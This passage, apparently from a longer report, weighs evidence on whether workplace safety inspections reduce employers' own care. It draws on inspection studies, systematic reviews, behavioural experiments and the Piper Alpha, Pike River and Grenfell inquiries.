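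Johnson's evidence suggests that employers did so to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, and perhaps not out of fear of OSHA. The American Economic Association, which published the paper, suggests that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. This partly fits the Robens committee's view that workers should take part in safety. But the workers had something to react to only because an inspector had visited, found violations and imposed a large fine, so press releases can add to the effect of inspections but can't replace them.

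### Choosing where to go

The committee thought that inspectors should concentrate on serious problems and stop trying to give every workplace a routine visit. Later evidence supports this part of its programme. In their 2023 paper, Johnson and colleagues used machine learning on the federal lottery data to estimate which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries, a much simpler rule and close to what the committee had in mind.

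These estimates describe what would have happened under a different policy, which OSHA has not tried in this form. They may also leave out the effect of selective visits on firms that know they will never be on the list. Those firms have less reason to fear an inspector, and Schubert and colleagues warn that safety could suffer at workplaces just below the threshold for high risk. Keeping some inspections random would preserve the threat of a visit and let researchers keep measuring whether inspections work.

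### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers who combine all the studies are more cautious than Levine was before Congress. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, searched the literature for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews mainly in medicine. They found 23 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and graded the evidence as low to very low in quality. A "low" grade means that further research is likely to change the estimate. Their main comparisons of injuries with and without inspection were these:

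| Type of study | Firms | Average follow-up | Change in injuries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1,402 | 21 months | 4% more | 10% fewer to 21% more |
| Before-and-after study with controls | 818 | 24 months | 13% fewer | 25% fewer to 2% more |
| Before-and-after study with controls | 818 | 48 months | 23% fewer | 36% to 8% fewer |

The 818 firms are almost certainly the Californian sample, which was the same size. Their improvement seems to have grown with time, though the confidence intervals overlap. If an inspection gradually led managers to leave safety to the state, the improvement should have shrunk. The Pennsylvania factories, however, lost their improvement within two years, so the studies disagree on how long the benefit lasts.

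The randomised trial in the first row is the review's best evidence for doubting that inspections work, although its interval is wide enough to include the Californian estimate. The other trial covered only about a dozen workplaces and found no difference in physical strain after a year. Mischke and colleagues concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of penalties is uncertain. They also thought that longer or more frequent inspections probably do not improve compliance, which supports the committee's doubts about simply adding visits.

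Schubert and colleagues pooled a larger set of twelve studies and found 25 per cent fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, with an interval of 3 to 43 per cent. The studies ranged from American coal mines in the 1970s to whole European countries, and I² was 99 per cent, meaning that almost all the variation in their results reflected real differences between them. This makes the average hard to interpret. The two newest studies alone gave 11 per cent, which is closer to the Californian and federal estimates and more believable.

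They did not grade the quality of the evidence, but the earlier review they updated, by Andersen and colleagues, had rated it as moderate for injuries and for compliance with the rules. In a 2022 review, Dyreborg and colleagues were confident that enforcement reduces accidents over three years or more, but only by about 5 per cent. The reviewers differ a good deal on the size of the effect, but none found that inspections generally make workplaces more dangerous.

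A few studies, however, found that some outcomes worsened after inspections. Schubert and colleagues cite one in which repeated violations became more common after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees, and less common at firms with 250 or more. In another, compensation claims from construction firms rose in the first year after a visit. Small firms seldom employ a safety specialist, so they may fix what the inspector points out but have nobody to keep it fixed. This partly supports the committee's view that lasting safety depends on management, but it does not show that the inspector made these firms less responsible.

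Schubert and colleagues found no studies of how inspections affect occupational disease, which kills far more people in Britain than workplace accidents do.

### One visit and a whole system

The committee worried more about a whole industry coming to rely on the state than about any single visit. Every firm in these studies, inspected or not, operates under the same laws and inspectorate, so such reliance would affect both groups equally and comparing them would not reveal it. Levine acknowledged a related gap when he told Congress that his method could not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

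An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that injuries per 1,000 workers come out as follows:

| | No inspectorate at all | Inspectorate exists, firm not visited | Firm after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry leans on inspectors | 80 | 100 | 91 |
| Industry fears inspectors | 120 | 100 | 91 |

A study that assigned inspections by lottery would compare the last two columns and show a 9 per cent fall in injuries in both rows. But having no inspectorate would leave the country better off in the first row and much worse off in the second.

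Measuring the effect of the whole system requires a change in the system itself, such as the introduction of the American Act in 1970. Mischke and colleagues cite the economist Viscusi, who found that the Act did not alter the trend in injury rates, which had been falling for decades. They also cite a review of three American studies, which found that new safety regulation in construction had no effect on injuries. A defender of the committee could argue that individual inspections prevented injuries but that other effects of the system offset the gain.

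Another possible explanation is that inspections are too rare to make a noticeable difference to national figures, even if each one reduces injuries. If inspectors visited one workplace in a hundred each year and each visit cut injuries by 9 per cent for five years, about 5 per cent of workplaces would be benefiting at any time, and total injuries would fall by less than half a per cent. British factories were inspected much more often, on a four-year cycle. If those visits had worked as well as Californian ones, the effect of each would have lasted until the next. But it is doubtful that such brief visits, with so little enforcement behind them, could have worked that well.

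The press releases Johnson studied come closer to testing the system, because they made enforcement more visible to firms that inspectors had not visited, and those firms took more care. This counts against the idea that a whole industry comes to rely on the state, but the firms were reacting to local news, while the committee was describing an attitude built up over generations. Another study in the 2026 review found that American companies that had committed violations in one state later committed fewer there and more in other states. This is more awkward for defenders of inspection, because these firms seem to have treated safety as a matter of satisfying a particular inspectorate, much as the committee said employers did.

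Cuts in inspection are the other possible test of the committee's argument. Schubert and colleagues report that the German state inspectorates had 3,600 inspectors in 1991 and 2,257 in 2023, and that their yearly visits fell by 79 per cent, from 624,014 to 133,564. Over much of the same period, Germany's rate of deaths at work fell by 7.2 per cent a year, faster than in any other country in Spence's comparison. These figures fit the committee's argument, but they leave out Germany's second set of inspectors, who are employed by the accident insurers. Their visits fell only from 543,157 to 502,859, so the total fell by about 45 per cent. German industry also changed enormously after reunification, which could also have affected the death rate. Schubert and colleagues say that the data needed to study the effect of German inspections are unavailable, partly because the insurers have not released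 theirs.

The number of inspectors fell in 43 per cent of 75 countries between 2009 and 2022. The United States has recently closed some OSHA offices and dismissed almost all the staff of the federal institute that researches safety at work. Schubert and colleagues expect these cuts to increase injuries and violations, but the studies they reviewed all date from before the pandemic and so do not test that prediction.

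## Interviews and experiments on whether outside checks reduce a firm's own effort

A manager may leave a danger alone because he expects the inspector to deal with it, because he does not know that it is dangerous, or because he knows but does not want to pay to fix it. Only the first of these is the reliance that the Robens committee described, and injury rates cannot distinguish it from the other two. Researchers have interviewed managers about their reasons, and experimenters have tested whether people try less hard when somebody controls them or checks their work.

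### Small firms that wait for the inspector

Some of the best support for the committee's argument comes from research on restaurants, pubs and takeaways. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied caterers in England and Wales (about 80, judging by the paper's figures). They read each firm's local authority record, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves, so they did not have to rely on the owner's own account of compliance.

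Over two-thirds of the firms were reactive about food safety. Their owners thought that finding breaches was the job of the environmental health officer, the local official who inspects food businesses, and they relied on the officer even to tell them what the law required. To them, compliance meant finishing the work the officer had listed at the last visit.

The food hygiene regulations of 1995, which applied to these firms, prescribed some details, such as hot and cold water at washbasins, but they also required each owner to identify and control the steps in his work that were critical to safety. This "hazard analysis" was a goal-setting duty of the kind that the committee hoped would make firms think for themselves. A quarter of the firms had never heard of it. Of the rest, a third had put their analysis in writing, and only half of those, or about one in eight of all the firms, had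 ever reviewed it.

The firms with written plans had needed help from the officer or a consultant. Officers often supplied a checklist of points to include, and owners who followed it then regarded the plan as the officer's responsibility. The committee had feared a very similar result, and the duty these firms were under was designed to prevent it.

But an owner who waits for the inspector might not do more without one. About 42 per cent of the owners did not understand what hazard analysis was or how to do it. Those who had attended seminars or received advisory visits had met more of the legal requirements. If the inspectors had stayed away, many of the others would probably have done nothing, though Yapp and Fairman had no uninspected firms to compare them with.

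Some owners also learned from lax enforcement that they could ignore the officer. One bakery still had no flyscreens about two years after an officer asked for them, and nobody mentioned it at the next inspection. Yapp and Fairman concluded that small firms were poorly suited to self-regulation because they lacked the necessary knowledge and management systems. Their study supports the committee's description of employers as passive but casts doubt on self-regulation as the remedy.

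HSE's *Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour* describes research on small hairdressing salons in six English local authorities. All the salons believed they were complying with the law, but formal compliance with the requirements on hazardous substances, electrical safety and risk assessment ranged from 19.5 to 61 per cent. Face-to-face contact did most to improve compliance. Placement officers from local colleges, as well as inspectors, persuaded salons to change some of their practices. Owners who wrongly believe they already comply are not leaving safety to the state, but they may not discover their mistake until somebody visits.

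Owners who break the rules may still care about safety. *Inside the black box of food safety* (2015) interviewed 29 Australian food business operators whom council inspectors had recently judged non-compliant, and found that they strongly believed food safety was important. People who have just failed an inspection have an obvious reason to say this, but the finding fits the British evidence that many owners did not understand what they were supposed to do.

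### What managers expected if enforcement stopped

For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 17 electroplating firms and 17 chemical companies in Washington and Ohio about why they had reduced pollution. The electroplating firms, which coat metal parts using toxic chemicals, had a median of 32 employees. All the electroplaters credited regulation or its enforcement with cleaning up their industry.

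Some of the improvements saved money. One firm cut its water bill from at least $2,000 a month to $126 after regulators made it change how it cooled its tanks. A man who ran his plating shop alone saved on chemicals by reusing rinse water, but said he probably would not have done so without the regulations. Only three electroplaters had looked for such savings unprompted. These firms had been neglecting their own interests, much as the committee would have expected, but outside pressure made them pay attention.

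One small electroplater did sound like the passive employer the Robens committee described. He admitted that he did not know all the rules, and he did what he thought was right and expected visiting officials to point out anything he had missed. But he also asked them to work with him, so he was somewhat willing to improve even though he relied on them.

The large chemical companies were much closer to the self-regulating firm that the committee wanted. They treated the law as a minimum and often went well beyond it, mainly to protect their reputation with neighbours and customers. Only one of the 17 chemical companies named inspections as a reason for a particular improvement, compared with more than a third of the electroplaters. Yet they had developed their own programmes in a heavily regulated industry, and some implied that they would not have reached their present standard without close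 inspection in the past.

The interviewers also asked what would happen if enforcement stopped. Most electroplaters expected the industry to get worse but thought their own firm would keep running its existing treatment equipment. Buying new equipment was less certain. One manager said that before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing". Managers at the chemical companies also expected firms to keep their existing systems, but doubted that they would keep paying for upgrades. Gunningham and colleagues do not report anyone who expected to take more care without inspectors.

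These managers were predicting their own good behaviour, and many of the companies approached had refused to take part, so the sample may well favour the conscientious. But a later study by Foley and colleagues, described in a literature review by the government agency Safe Work Australia, tracked injuries before and after the repeal of a rule. Washington State had introduced a rule on ergonomics (the design of work to suit the body), then repealed it after an industry campaign. Musculoskeletal disorders among workers declined after the rule came in, but began to increase again before the repeal, apparently because firms already expected the rule to go, and the increase continued afterwards. If the rule had been suppressing firms' own efforts, injuries should have kept falling without it.

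### Fines, distrust and crowding out

The best-known evidence that outside control can backfire comes from a field experiment on parents. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, each time they were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres rose to roughly twice their earlier level, while the four centres without a fine saw no such change. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept arriving late.

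Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt obliged not to keep a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. The fine's lasting effect matters for the committee's argument because, if a century of rules had changed how employers thought about safety, repealing the rules might not restore their earlier attitudes for years. The possible delay also limits what one can conclude from the quick rise in injuries in Washington.

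The average British fine of £40 in 1970 was small enough to work as a price in the same way, but inspectors prosecuted so rarely that few employers paid it. The parents also learned nothing from the fine about the harm they were doing. An inspector, however, may find a danger that the employer had missed, and the employer must still fix it after paying a fine.

Fines do not always backfire. In a 2012 *Management Science* paper, Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found that video-rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time, although the effect faded. Those customers were already paying for a service, so the fee had less goodwill to undermine. An employer who guards his machines out of concern for his workers resembles the parents, while one who has always treated safety as a cost is more like the video customers.

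Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied control without fines in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in a laboratory and gave one of them, the "agent", 120 points. The agent could give any number of these to the other student, the "principal", who received double that number. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to require a small minimum or leave the amount up to the agent.

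Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of 12.2 if controlled and 25.1 if left free. With a minimum of 20, the averages were closer, at 25.4 and 26.7, because the stricter requirement forced more from agents who would have given little. Agents who reacted badly said they took the demand as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed the minimum themselves, the drop largely disappeared, presumably because the agents no longer felt that the principal distrusted them.

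This suggests that light control by someone who plainly distrusts you is the worst kind. A law that applies to every employer is more like the minimum the experimenters set, though an inspector who treats a careful manager as a suspect could still provoke resentment.

The effect was weaker when the experiment was repeated. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 students in all. Control again discouraged some people, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

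Both experiments are hard to apply to a company. The agents were deciding how generous to be with their own points, while a factory manager spends the firm's money and answers to directors. A manager who resents the inspector may still order a machine guard because the firm could be prosecuted. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also had no dangers for anyone to overlook, and much of an inspector's job is spotting dangers that others have missed.

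### When somebody else checks too

The committee feared that if a firm appointed a safety officer, everyone else would feel less responsible for safety. Experiments in which two checkers examine the same thing resemble that situation more closely than experiments on fines do.

Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch reported one such experiment in *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023). They asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently already checked. Late in the task, after seeing that the robot was usually right, those working with it found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same defects. Both groups searched for about the same time, so those working with the robot seem to have paid less attention without deciding to do less work.

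Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine before a patient receives it. In a 2021 study in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but the second nurse hardly ever checked independently. Double checks that weren't independent were not associated with fewer errors than a single check. The study was observational, so it cannot show how carefully the first nurse would have worked alone.

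A second check can reduce the first checker's care and still be worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm finds 80 per cent of its hazards by itself and that an inspector finds half of those it misses. Together they find:

0.80 + (0.20 × 0.5) = 90 per cent

If the firm relaxes and finds only 70 per cent, the total is still 85 per cent. The inspector's presence does harm only if the firm's own rate falls below 60 per cent. But if the inspector mostly overlooks the same hazards as the firm, he adds little, and even a small drop in the firm's care makes things worse.

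Before 1974, an inspector visited an ordinary British factory about once every four years, so a manager had little reason to assume that he had recently checked the guard on a press. The kind of reliance seen in the experiment is more likely where an outsider examines every important item before it is used, as in the licensing of dangerous plant. The committee gave a similar warning about such licensing.

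### Inspectors as allies of a firm's safety staff

A safety manager may want to stop a machine that a production manager wants to keep running, and an inspector can change whose decision prevails. The idea that outside control crowds out a firm's own effort overlooks such disagreements, because it treats the firm as if it were one person.

When Gunningham and colleagues asked a respondent at an electroplating firm how the owner had come to spend money on environmental measures, the respondent answered, "Fear basically". The owner had agreed after learning he could be fined. At another firm, the owner acted after hearing that somebody at a company where several of the staff used to work had been jailed. These employees wanted the improvements anyway, and the threat of punishment helped them get the money.

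Outside pressure can also be counterproductive. One owner told his workers that they would lose their pay rise if the firm was fined. This may have made them more careful, but it also gave them a reason to keep quiet about spills.

*A Study of Safety Representation in Mining and Construction* (Codrington, 1985) concluded that the law and the state's inspectors were a critical resource for British safety representatives who wanted to act effectively. It drew on 112 interviews in the Scottish coalfields in 1980 and 1981, nearly all at three collieries, and on a smaller survey of building sites in 1982. Representatives still adapted their role to what they thought interested management, and how much they used their rights depended heavily on individual initiative.

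Codrington also rejected the committee's account of apathy. In 1971 the National Institute of Industrial Psychology had published a study that traced over 2,000 accidents to the continuous pressures of production. If that is right, a representative who asks for a safer but slower method needs some way to make managers listen. There was already evidence that some building companies had told site managers to resist representatives' requests for time off for training and inspections.

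The committee hoped that involving workers would overcome apathy through cooperation. Barrett and James (1981), in *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*, suggest that the regulations on representatives may have owed more to the policy of extending collective bargaining than to this hope. According to Codrington, the Health and Safety Commission told its inspectors that they need not normally check whether employers were respecting representatives' rights unless a union or representative asked. Representatives who were too timid to complain, or did not know their rights, could therefore expect little help from inspectors.

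### Firm size, expertise and the meaning of approval

Small firms are the most likely to rely on an inspector because they often have nobody else to ask. Only 16 per cent of the caterers in Yapp and Fairman's study had effective management systems, and most of those employed more than 50 people. But small firms also have the most to learn from a visit. An officer who explains why a requirement matters, and returns to see what the owner has done, is less likely to create dependence than one who leaves a list and doesn't follow up.

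Safe Work Australia describes a study by Vickers and colleagues that divided small firms into avoiders, reactors and proactive learners. Avoiders make little effort that an inspector could reduce, and reactors wait to be told what to do. Proactive learners make more effort on their own, so needless distrust could do real damage.

An inspector may know less about the process than a large firm's own specialists. His visit can still help them get money for safety, but if he finds nothing wrong, a production manager can cite the clean report against a safety manager who wants to spend more.

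The UK government has noted that many businesses use regulators' visits "to receive validation of their efforts in achieving compliance". This is harmless if the manager knows what the inspector examined, but dangerous if he takes a brief visit as proof that the whole workplace is safe. Approval may also mean different things in different places, since businesses in another set of UK government case studies reported that local authorities interpreted regulations differently.

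An inspector can reduce this risk by examining how the firm finds its hazards as well as the hazards themselves, because a manager who has to show how he looks for hazards cannot easily treat the search as the inspector's job. Inspectors in California did this when they cited firms for failing to train workers or investigate accidents, and injuries fell more after those visits.

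## What disaster inquiries found: Piper Alpha, Pike River and Grenfell

After a disaster, an official inquiry can question managers and inspectors and compare an inspector's notes with what was wrong on the site. Three such inquiries bear directly on the Robens committee's argument. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, the state still relied heavily on detailed regulations and inspections. The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and the Grenfell tower block in London were both subject to broad duties of the kind the committee recommended. If detailed rules were the main cause of neglect, the mine and the tower should have been better run than the platform.

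### Piper Alpha and its inspectors

Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry that lasted 13 months. Vielvoye (1990) summarised Cullen's report for the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

Cullen concluded that the disaster began when one of two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas, stopped working. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which was out of use for maintenance. They did not know that somebody had removed its pressure safety valve and that the cover fitted in its place was not leak-tight. Under the platform's permit-to-work system, a central office issued a permit for each job so that it would not conflict with other work, but both this system and the handover between shifts failed.

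The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual during diving operations, despite a recommendation to stop doing so. Even if the pumps had started, scale in the pipes would have blocked many of the nozzles. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea.

Parliament passed the first offshore safety law in 1971, after the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the system before Piper Alpha as rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation and depended on inspection for enforcement. The general duties of the 1974 Act had also applied offshore since 1977, so operators already had goals to meet as well as rules to follow.

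Department of Energy inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen judged these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to find. Understaffing and poor guidance were partly to blame, but Cullen also doubted that inspections of this type could show how well an operator was managing safety. More inspectors doing the same work would therefore not have been enough.

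John Wakeham, the energy secretary, described this finding more gently, telling MPs that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms" (Hansard, 1990). That is hard to reconcile with the word "superficial". Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. That would be about 27 installations per inspector. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two men were probably counting different staff.

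Cullen also criticised the regulations in terms similar to the Robens committee's. He said that many of them imposed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology, and he saw a danger that compliance would take precedence over wider safety considerations. In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), he added that too much prescription may weaken the sense of responsibility a duty holder should have.

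Cullen found that Occidental's managers had a superficial attitude to major hazards and took the absence of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working. This is the best support for the Robens diagnosis from any of the three disasters, but it doesn't show that inspectors had made Occidental apathetic. In 2018, according to Energy Voice, Cullen recalled that the managers had rejected fireproofing and seabed valves as impractical. Managers who reject a precaution as impractical have considered the danger and decided against spending the money, rather than left it to an inspector.

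A fatal accident in September 1987 had also given Occidental a clear warning. The Department of Energy investigated, and a court fined the company. Wakeham confirmed that the permit system had broken down in that accident too, and Dobson said Occidental had not changed its arrangements afterwards. The Robens committee might have concluded that Occidental treated safety law as a nuisance imposed from outside. Kinnock, who blamed weak enforcement for the neglect of safety in factories, might have concluded that the penalty was too small to change anything. Both explanations fit. *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (The Independent, 1993) gives some support to the second, saying that the oil companies had run the industry virtually on their own terms.

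### Safety cases offshore

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should submit a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe to operate. Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and HSE dates their introduction to 31 May 1993.

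A safety case must show that the operator's management system is adequate to meet its legal duties and that it has proper arrangements for auditing that system. It must also show that the operator has identified all the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. For a permit-to-work system, the operator would have to explain how it checks that workers use the permits properly, whereas Occidental's managers had relied on not hearing of any problems.

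The offshore rules gave HSE more power than the 1984 regulations had given it over chemical works and similar sites on land. On land, HSE could demand improvements to a safety case but did not formally accept or reject it. Offshore, an operator could not legally run an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case, and HSE could prosecute if the operator then failed to follow the procedures in that case. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

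This solution owes as much to the Robens committee's critics as to the committee itself. The operator chooses the methods, as Robens wanted, but an official must be satisfied before work begins. In 1979 an official advisory committee had warned that strongly interventionist licensing tends to shift responsibility away from the operator. Cullen knew of that warning but still recommended formal acceptance because of the particular hazards offshore.

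Cullen did not want to abolish detailed rules either. After the disaster, the government required operators to install emergency shutdown valves in specified positions, and he later cited this as an example of a strict duty. He distinguished rules on how a firm must look for hazards from rules on which precautions it must take, and he mainly wanted to limit the second kind. The government had made four new sets of offshore regulations by March 1996, according to Hansard (1996). One of them, from 1995, simply required "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion.

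In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1991), Wakeham said that Cullen's conclusions drew on those of the Robens committee, and that the regulator should probe the operator's assessments, audit its monitoring and "test the actual results". Responsibility for offshore safety moved from Wakeham's department to HSE, as Cullen had recommended. Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, so he based the recommendation on other grounds.

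The debate also exposed a weakness in any system that depends on a firm's own account of its risks. Chris Mullin, a Labour MP, said that contract workers who asked about safety feared having "not required back" put on their files. Wakeham asked for evidence and promised to act on it. If workers are afraid to report that nobody follows a procedure, a safety case that relies on that procedure can misstate how the work is done.

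### Pike River after the change of law

New Zealand is a harder test of the committee's ideas because it had already changed its law. The Pike River coal mine, on the South Island, exploded on 19 November 2010. Twenty-nine men died, and two others escaped from the access tunnel. The Pike River Royal Commission concluded in its *Commission's Report* (2012) that a large volume of methane had ignited. Methane occurs naturally in coal and is explosive when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air, so a mine needs good ventilation and constant monitoring.

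In the 48 days before the Pike River explosion, workers and supervisors underground reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times, an average of one report a day. The company, which had no other mine and was borrowing to keep going, continued mining. It had predicted that it would produce over a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008, but had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total. In September 2010 it began hydro mining, which cuts coal with jets of water and releases large quantities of methane, although the mine's ventilation and drainage systems could not handle that much gas.

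The Royal Commission found that the directors and senior managers had given too little attention to safety as they pushed to produce coal. This looks more like the production pressure Nichols and Armstrong described than simple apathy. The commission also found that the Department of Labour had assumed the company was obeying the law, despite ample evidence that it was not, and that the department should have stopped the mine from operating.

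New Zealand once supervised its coal mines closely. Under the Coal Mines Act 1979, specialist inspectors visited large mines every week and small ones every month. Companies needed an inspector to approve their plans before they could carry out the work. The Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 adopted most of the Robens committee's legislative proposals, including a general duty on employers to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe.

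Inspections became much less frequent. In the year to June 1997, inspectors made 157 visits to 18 underground coal mines, an average of 8.7 each. By the late 2000s the department planned four visits a year to each mine. A visit to a large mine lasted four to eight hours, so four visits would provide 16 to 32 hours of inspection a year. Inspectors also announced their visits in advance.

The Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform* records that only two inspectors were left to cover underground coal mining, and they had other duties. They were responsible for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries, and neither had expertise in hydro mining. From December 2006 to April 2008, New Zealand had only one mining inspector.

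The new law should have changed what inspectors looked for as well as how often they came. Checking compliance with a general duty takes more expertise than checking for a prescribed fitting. Michael Firmin, one of the two inspectors, said his managers thought any inspector could check a company's systems. But the Pike River Royal Commission found the department had never trained its inspectors to audit those systems. Firmin could ask a mine to show him its ventilation, but said he needed "the qualifications to ask, is it adequate?" His colleague's training in ventilation had covered ordinary workplaces such as factories and warehouses.

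The rate of serious injuries in mining rose during the 1990s while inspections fell. If the committee's argument were right, mining companies should have taken more care as inspectors withdrew. According to the inspectorate's report for 1995, mine operators thought that fewer inspections and a lack of mining regulations had contributed to the rise. They were asking for the rules and inspections that the committee thought made industry passive. However, this is only a few years' data from a small industry, and companies may have had their own reasons for wanting clearer rules.

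The old system had its own failures. A fire at the Boatmans No. 4 mine killed four people in 1985, while the Coal Mines Act was in force. Scoop's *Final Report* notes that the Pike River commission of inquiry was New Zealand's twelfth into coal mining disasters in about 130 years.

The Royal Commission on Pike River considered the 1992 Act generally fit for purpose and did not blame the Robens model behind it. It said New Zealand had gone wrong mainly in implementing and administering the Act. Robens had wanted detailed guidance for particular industries, worker participation and an independent regulator concerned only with safety. New Zealand's coal mines had no approved codes of practice, inspectors had no routine contact with workers' representatives, and the regulator, the Department of Labour, had many other functions.

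This is a fair defence of what Robens wrote, though people can excuse almost any policy by blaming its implementation. In New Zealand, the poor implementation came partly from the policy itself. Officials increasingly saw safety as the operator's responsibility, and concluded that the state needed only less frequent, more targeted inspection. Robens had wanted inspectors to spend the time they saved on the most serious hazards, which plainly include underground coal mines, but New Zealand reduced inspection without redirecting the time to those hazards.

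The Australian states of Queensland and New South Wales also place broad duties on employers, but the commission praised them for keeping their mining law and administration up to date. Queensland planned its inspections by assessing the hazards at each mine. New Zealand's overall rate of injuries and deaths at work was about a third higher than Australia's. That comparison covers every industry, so it cannot isolate the effect of mine inspection, but it suggests that broad duties need not lead the state to neglect safety.

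RNZ (2012) reported that the commission's 16 recommendations included tougher mining regulations and a new agency concerned solely with safety. The commission also wanted unions to be able to appoint check inspectors who could close an unsafe mine. In 2013 the government created the agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, and made detailed regulations for mining. The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 followed the Australian model law and required company directors to exercise due diligence over safety. New Zealand kept its broad duties and restored much of the specialist supervision it had given up.

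A separate investigation in 2013 examined the regulator's conduct. Engineering News' *Pike River report assigns no blame* quotes David Smol, the senior official responsible, who accepted that the regulator's performance "was not acceptable" and apologised to the families.

### Grenfell Tower and the status of guidance

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the walls with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In the UK government's formal response to the public inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the deputy prime minister apologised for the state's failure to keep the residents safe.

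English building law moved in 1985 from detailed rules to functional requirements, which are goal-setting duties applied to buildings. One requires a building's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains that the Building Act 1984 lets ministers approve documents that give practical guidance on the requirements. The main guidance on fire was Approved Document B.

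The first stage of the Grenfell inquiry found that the refurbished tower did not comply with the building regulations. The law therefore covered the danger, unlike the old fencing rule, but nobody had made sure that the wall complied.

Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, published an independent review of building regulations and fire safety in 2018. She found that the people who needed the regulations and guidance often did not read them or misunderstood them. She also described "indifference", meaning that firms mainly aimed to build as quickly and cheaply as possible. Some used ambiguities in the guidance to avoid doing more. This is close to the apathy Robens described, but it was common under the kind of law he recommended.

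The inquiry's final report reached similar conclusions in September 2024. Builders and designers had treated Approved Document B as if it were the law, and checked whether a wall met the guidance instead of asking whether it would resist fire. The guidance was also defective. It relied partly on Class 0, a classification that dealt mainly with how a material's surface behaved in a fire. A panel with a core that burned violently could still have a surface that performed well in the test. In 2001 a large-scale test for the government had shown how dangerous such panels were, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance.

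Some manufacturers had made things worse by misleading the market about how their products behaved in fire. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed the extent of the danger. A manager who relies on a false certificate may be careless, but he may also have been deceived. Changing the number of rules would not have prevented the deception unless somebody checked the tests.

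At Grenfell, everyone involved in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for making sure they were safe. Firms relied on one another, on certificates and on the local council. The council's building control department had to decide whether the refurbishment complied, and it failed to do so properly. The inquiry also criticised the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control elsewhere, for being unwilling to upset its customers.

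This supports the Robens committee's worry about responsibility but not its remedy. A broad requirement was supposed to make designers think for themselves, but many turned to the guidance for something more definite. Cullen had already complained that guidance for the offshore industry discouraged firms from considering alternatives.

Hackitt wanted to keep a system based on outcomes but give it a much stronger regulator. The government went further and in 2018 introduced a prescriptive rule banning combustible materials from the outer walls of new high-rise residential buildings. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new Building Safety Regulator must approve the design of such buildings before construction starts, and those responsible for them must prepare a safety case once people live there. The regulator began within HSE. Developers complained of long delays in getting approval, and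 in January 2026 the government moved the regulator into a separate body.

The guidance is still under review. The inquiry recommended that each section carry a clear warning that the legal requirements are in the regulations. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists this recommendation as accepted in full but still in progress. According to the report, the government will publish recommendations for updating Approved Document B in 2027, ten years after the fire.

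### The cases that inquiries do not examine

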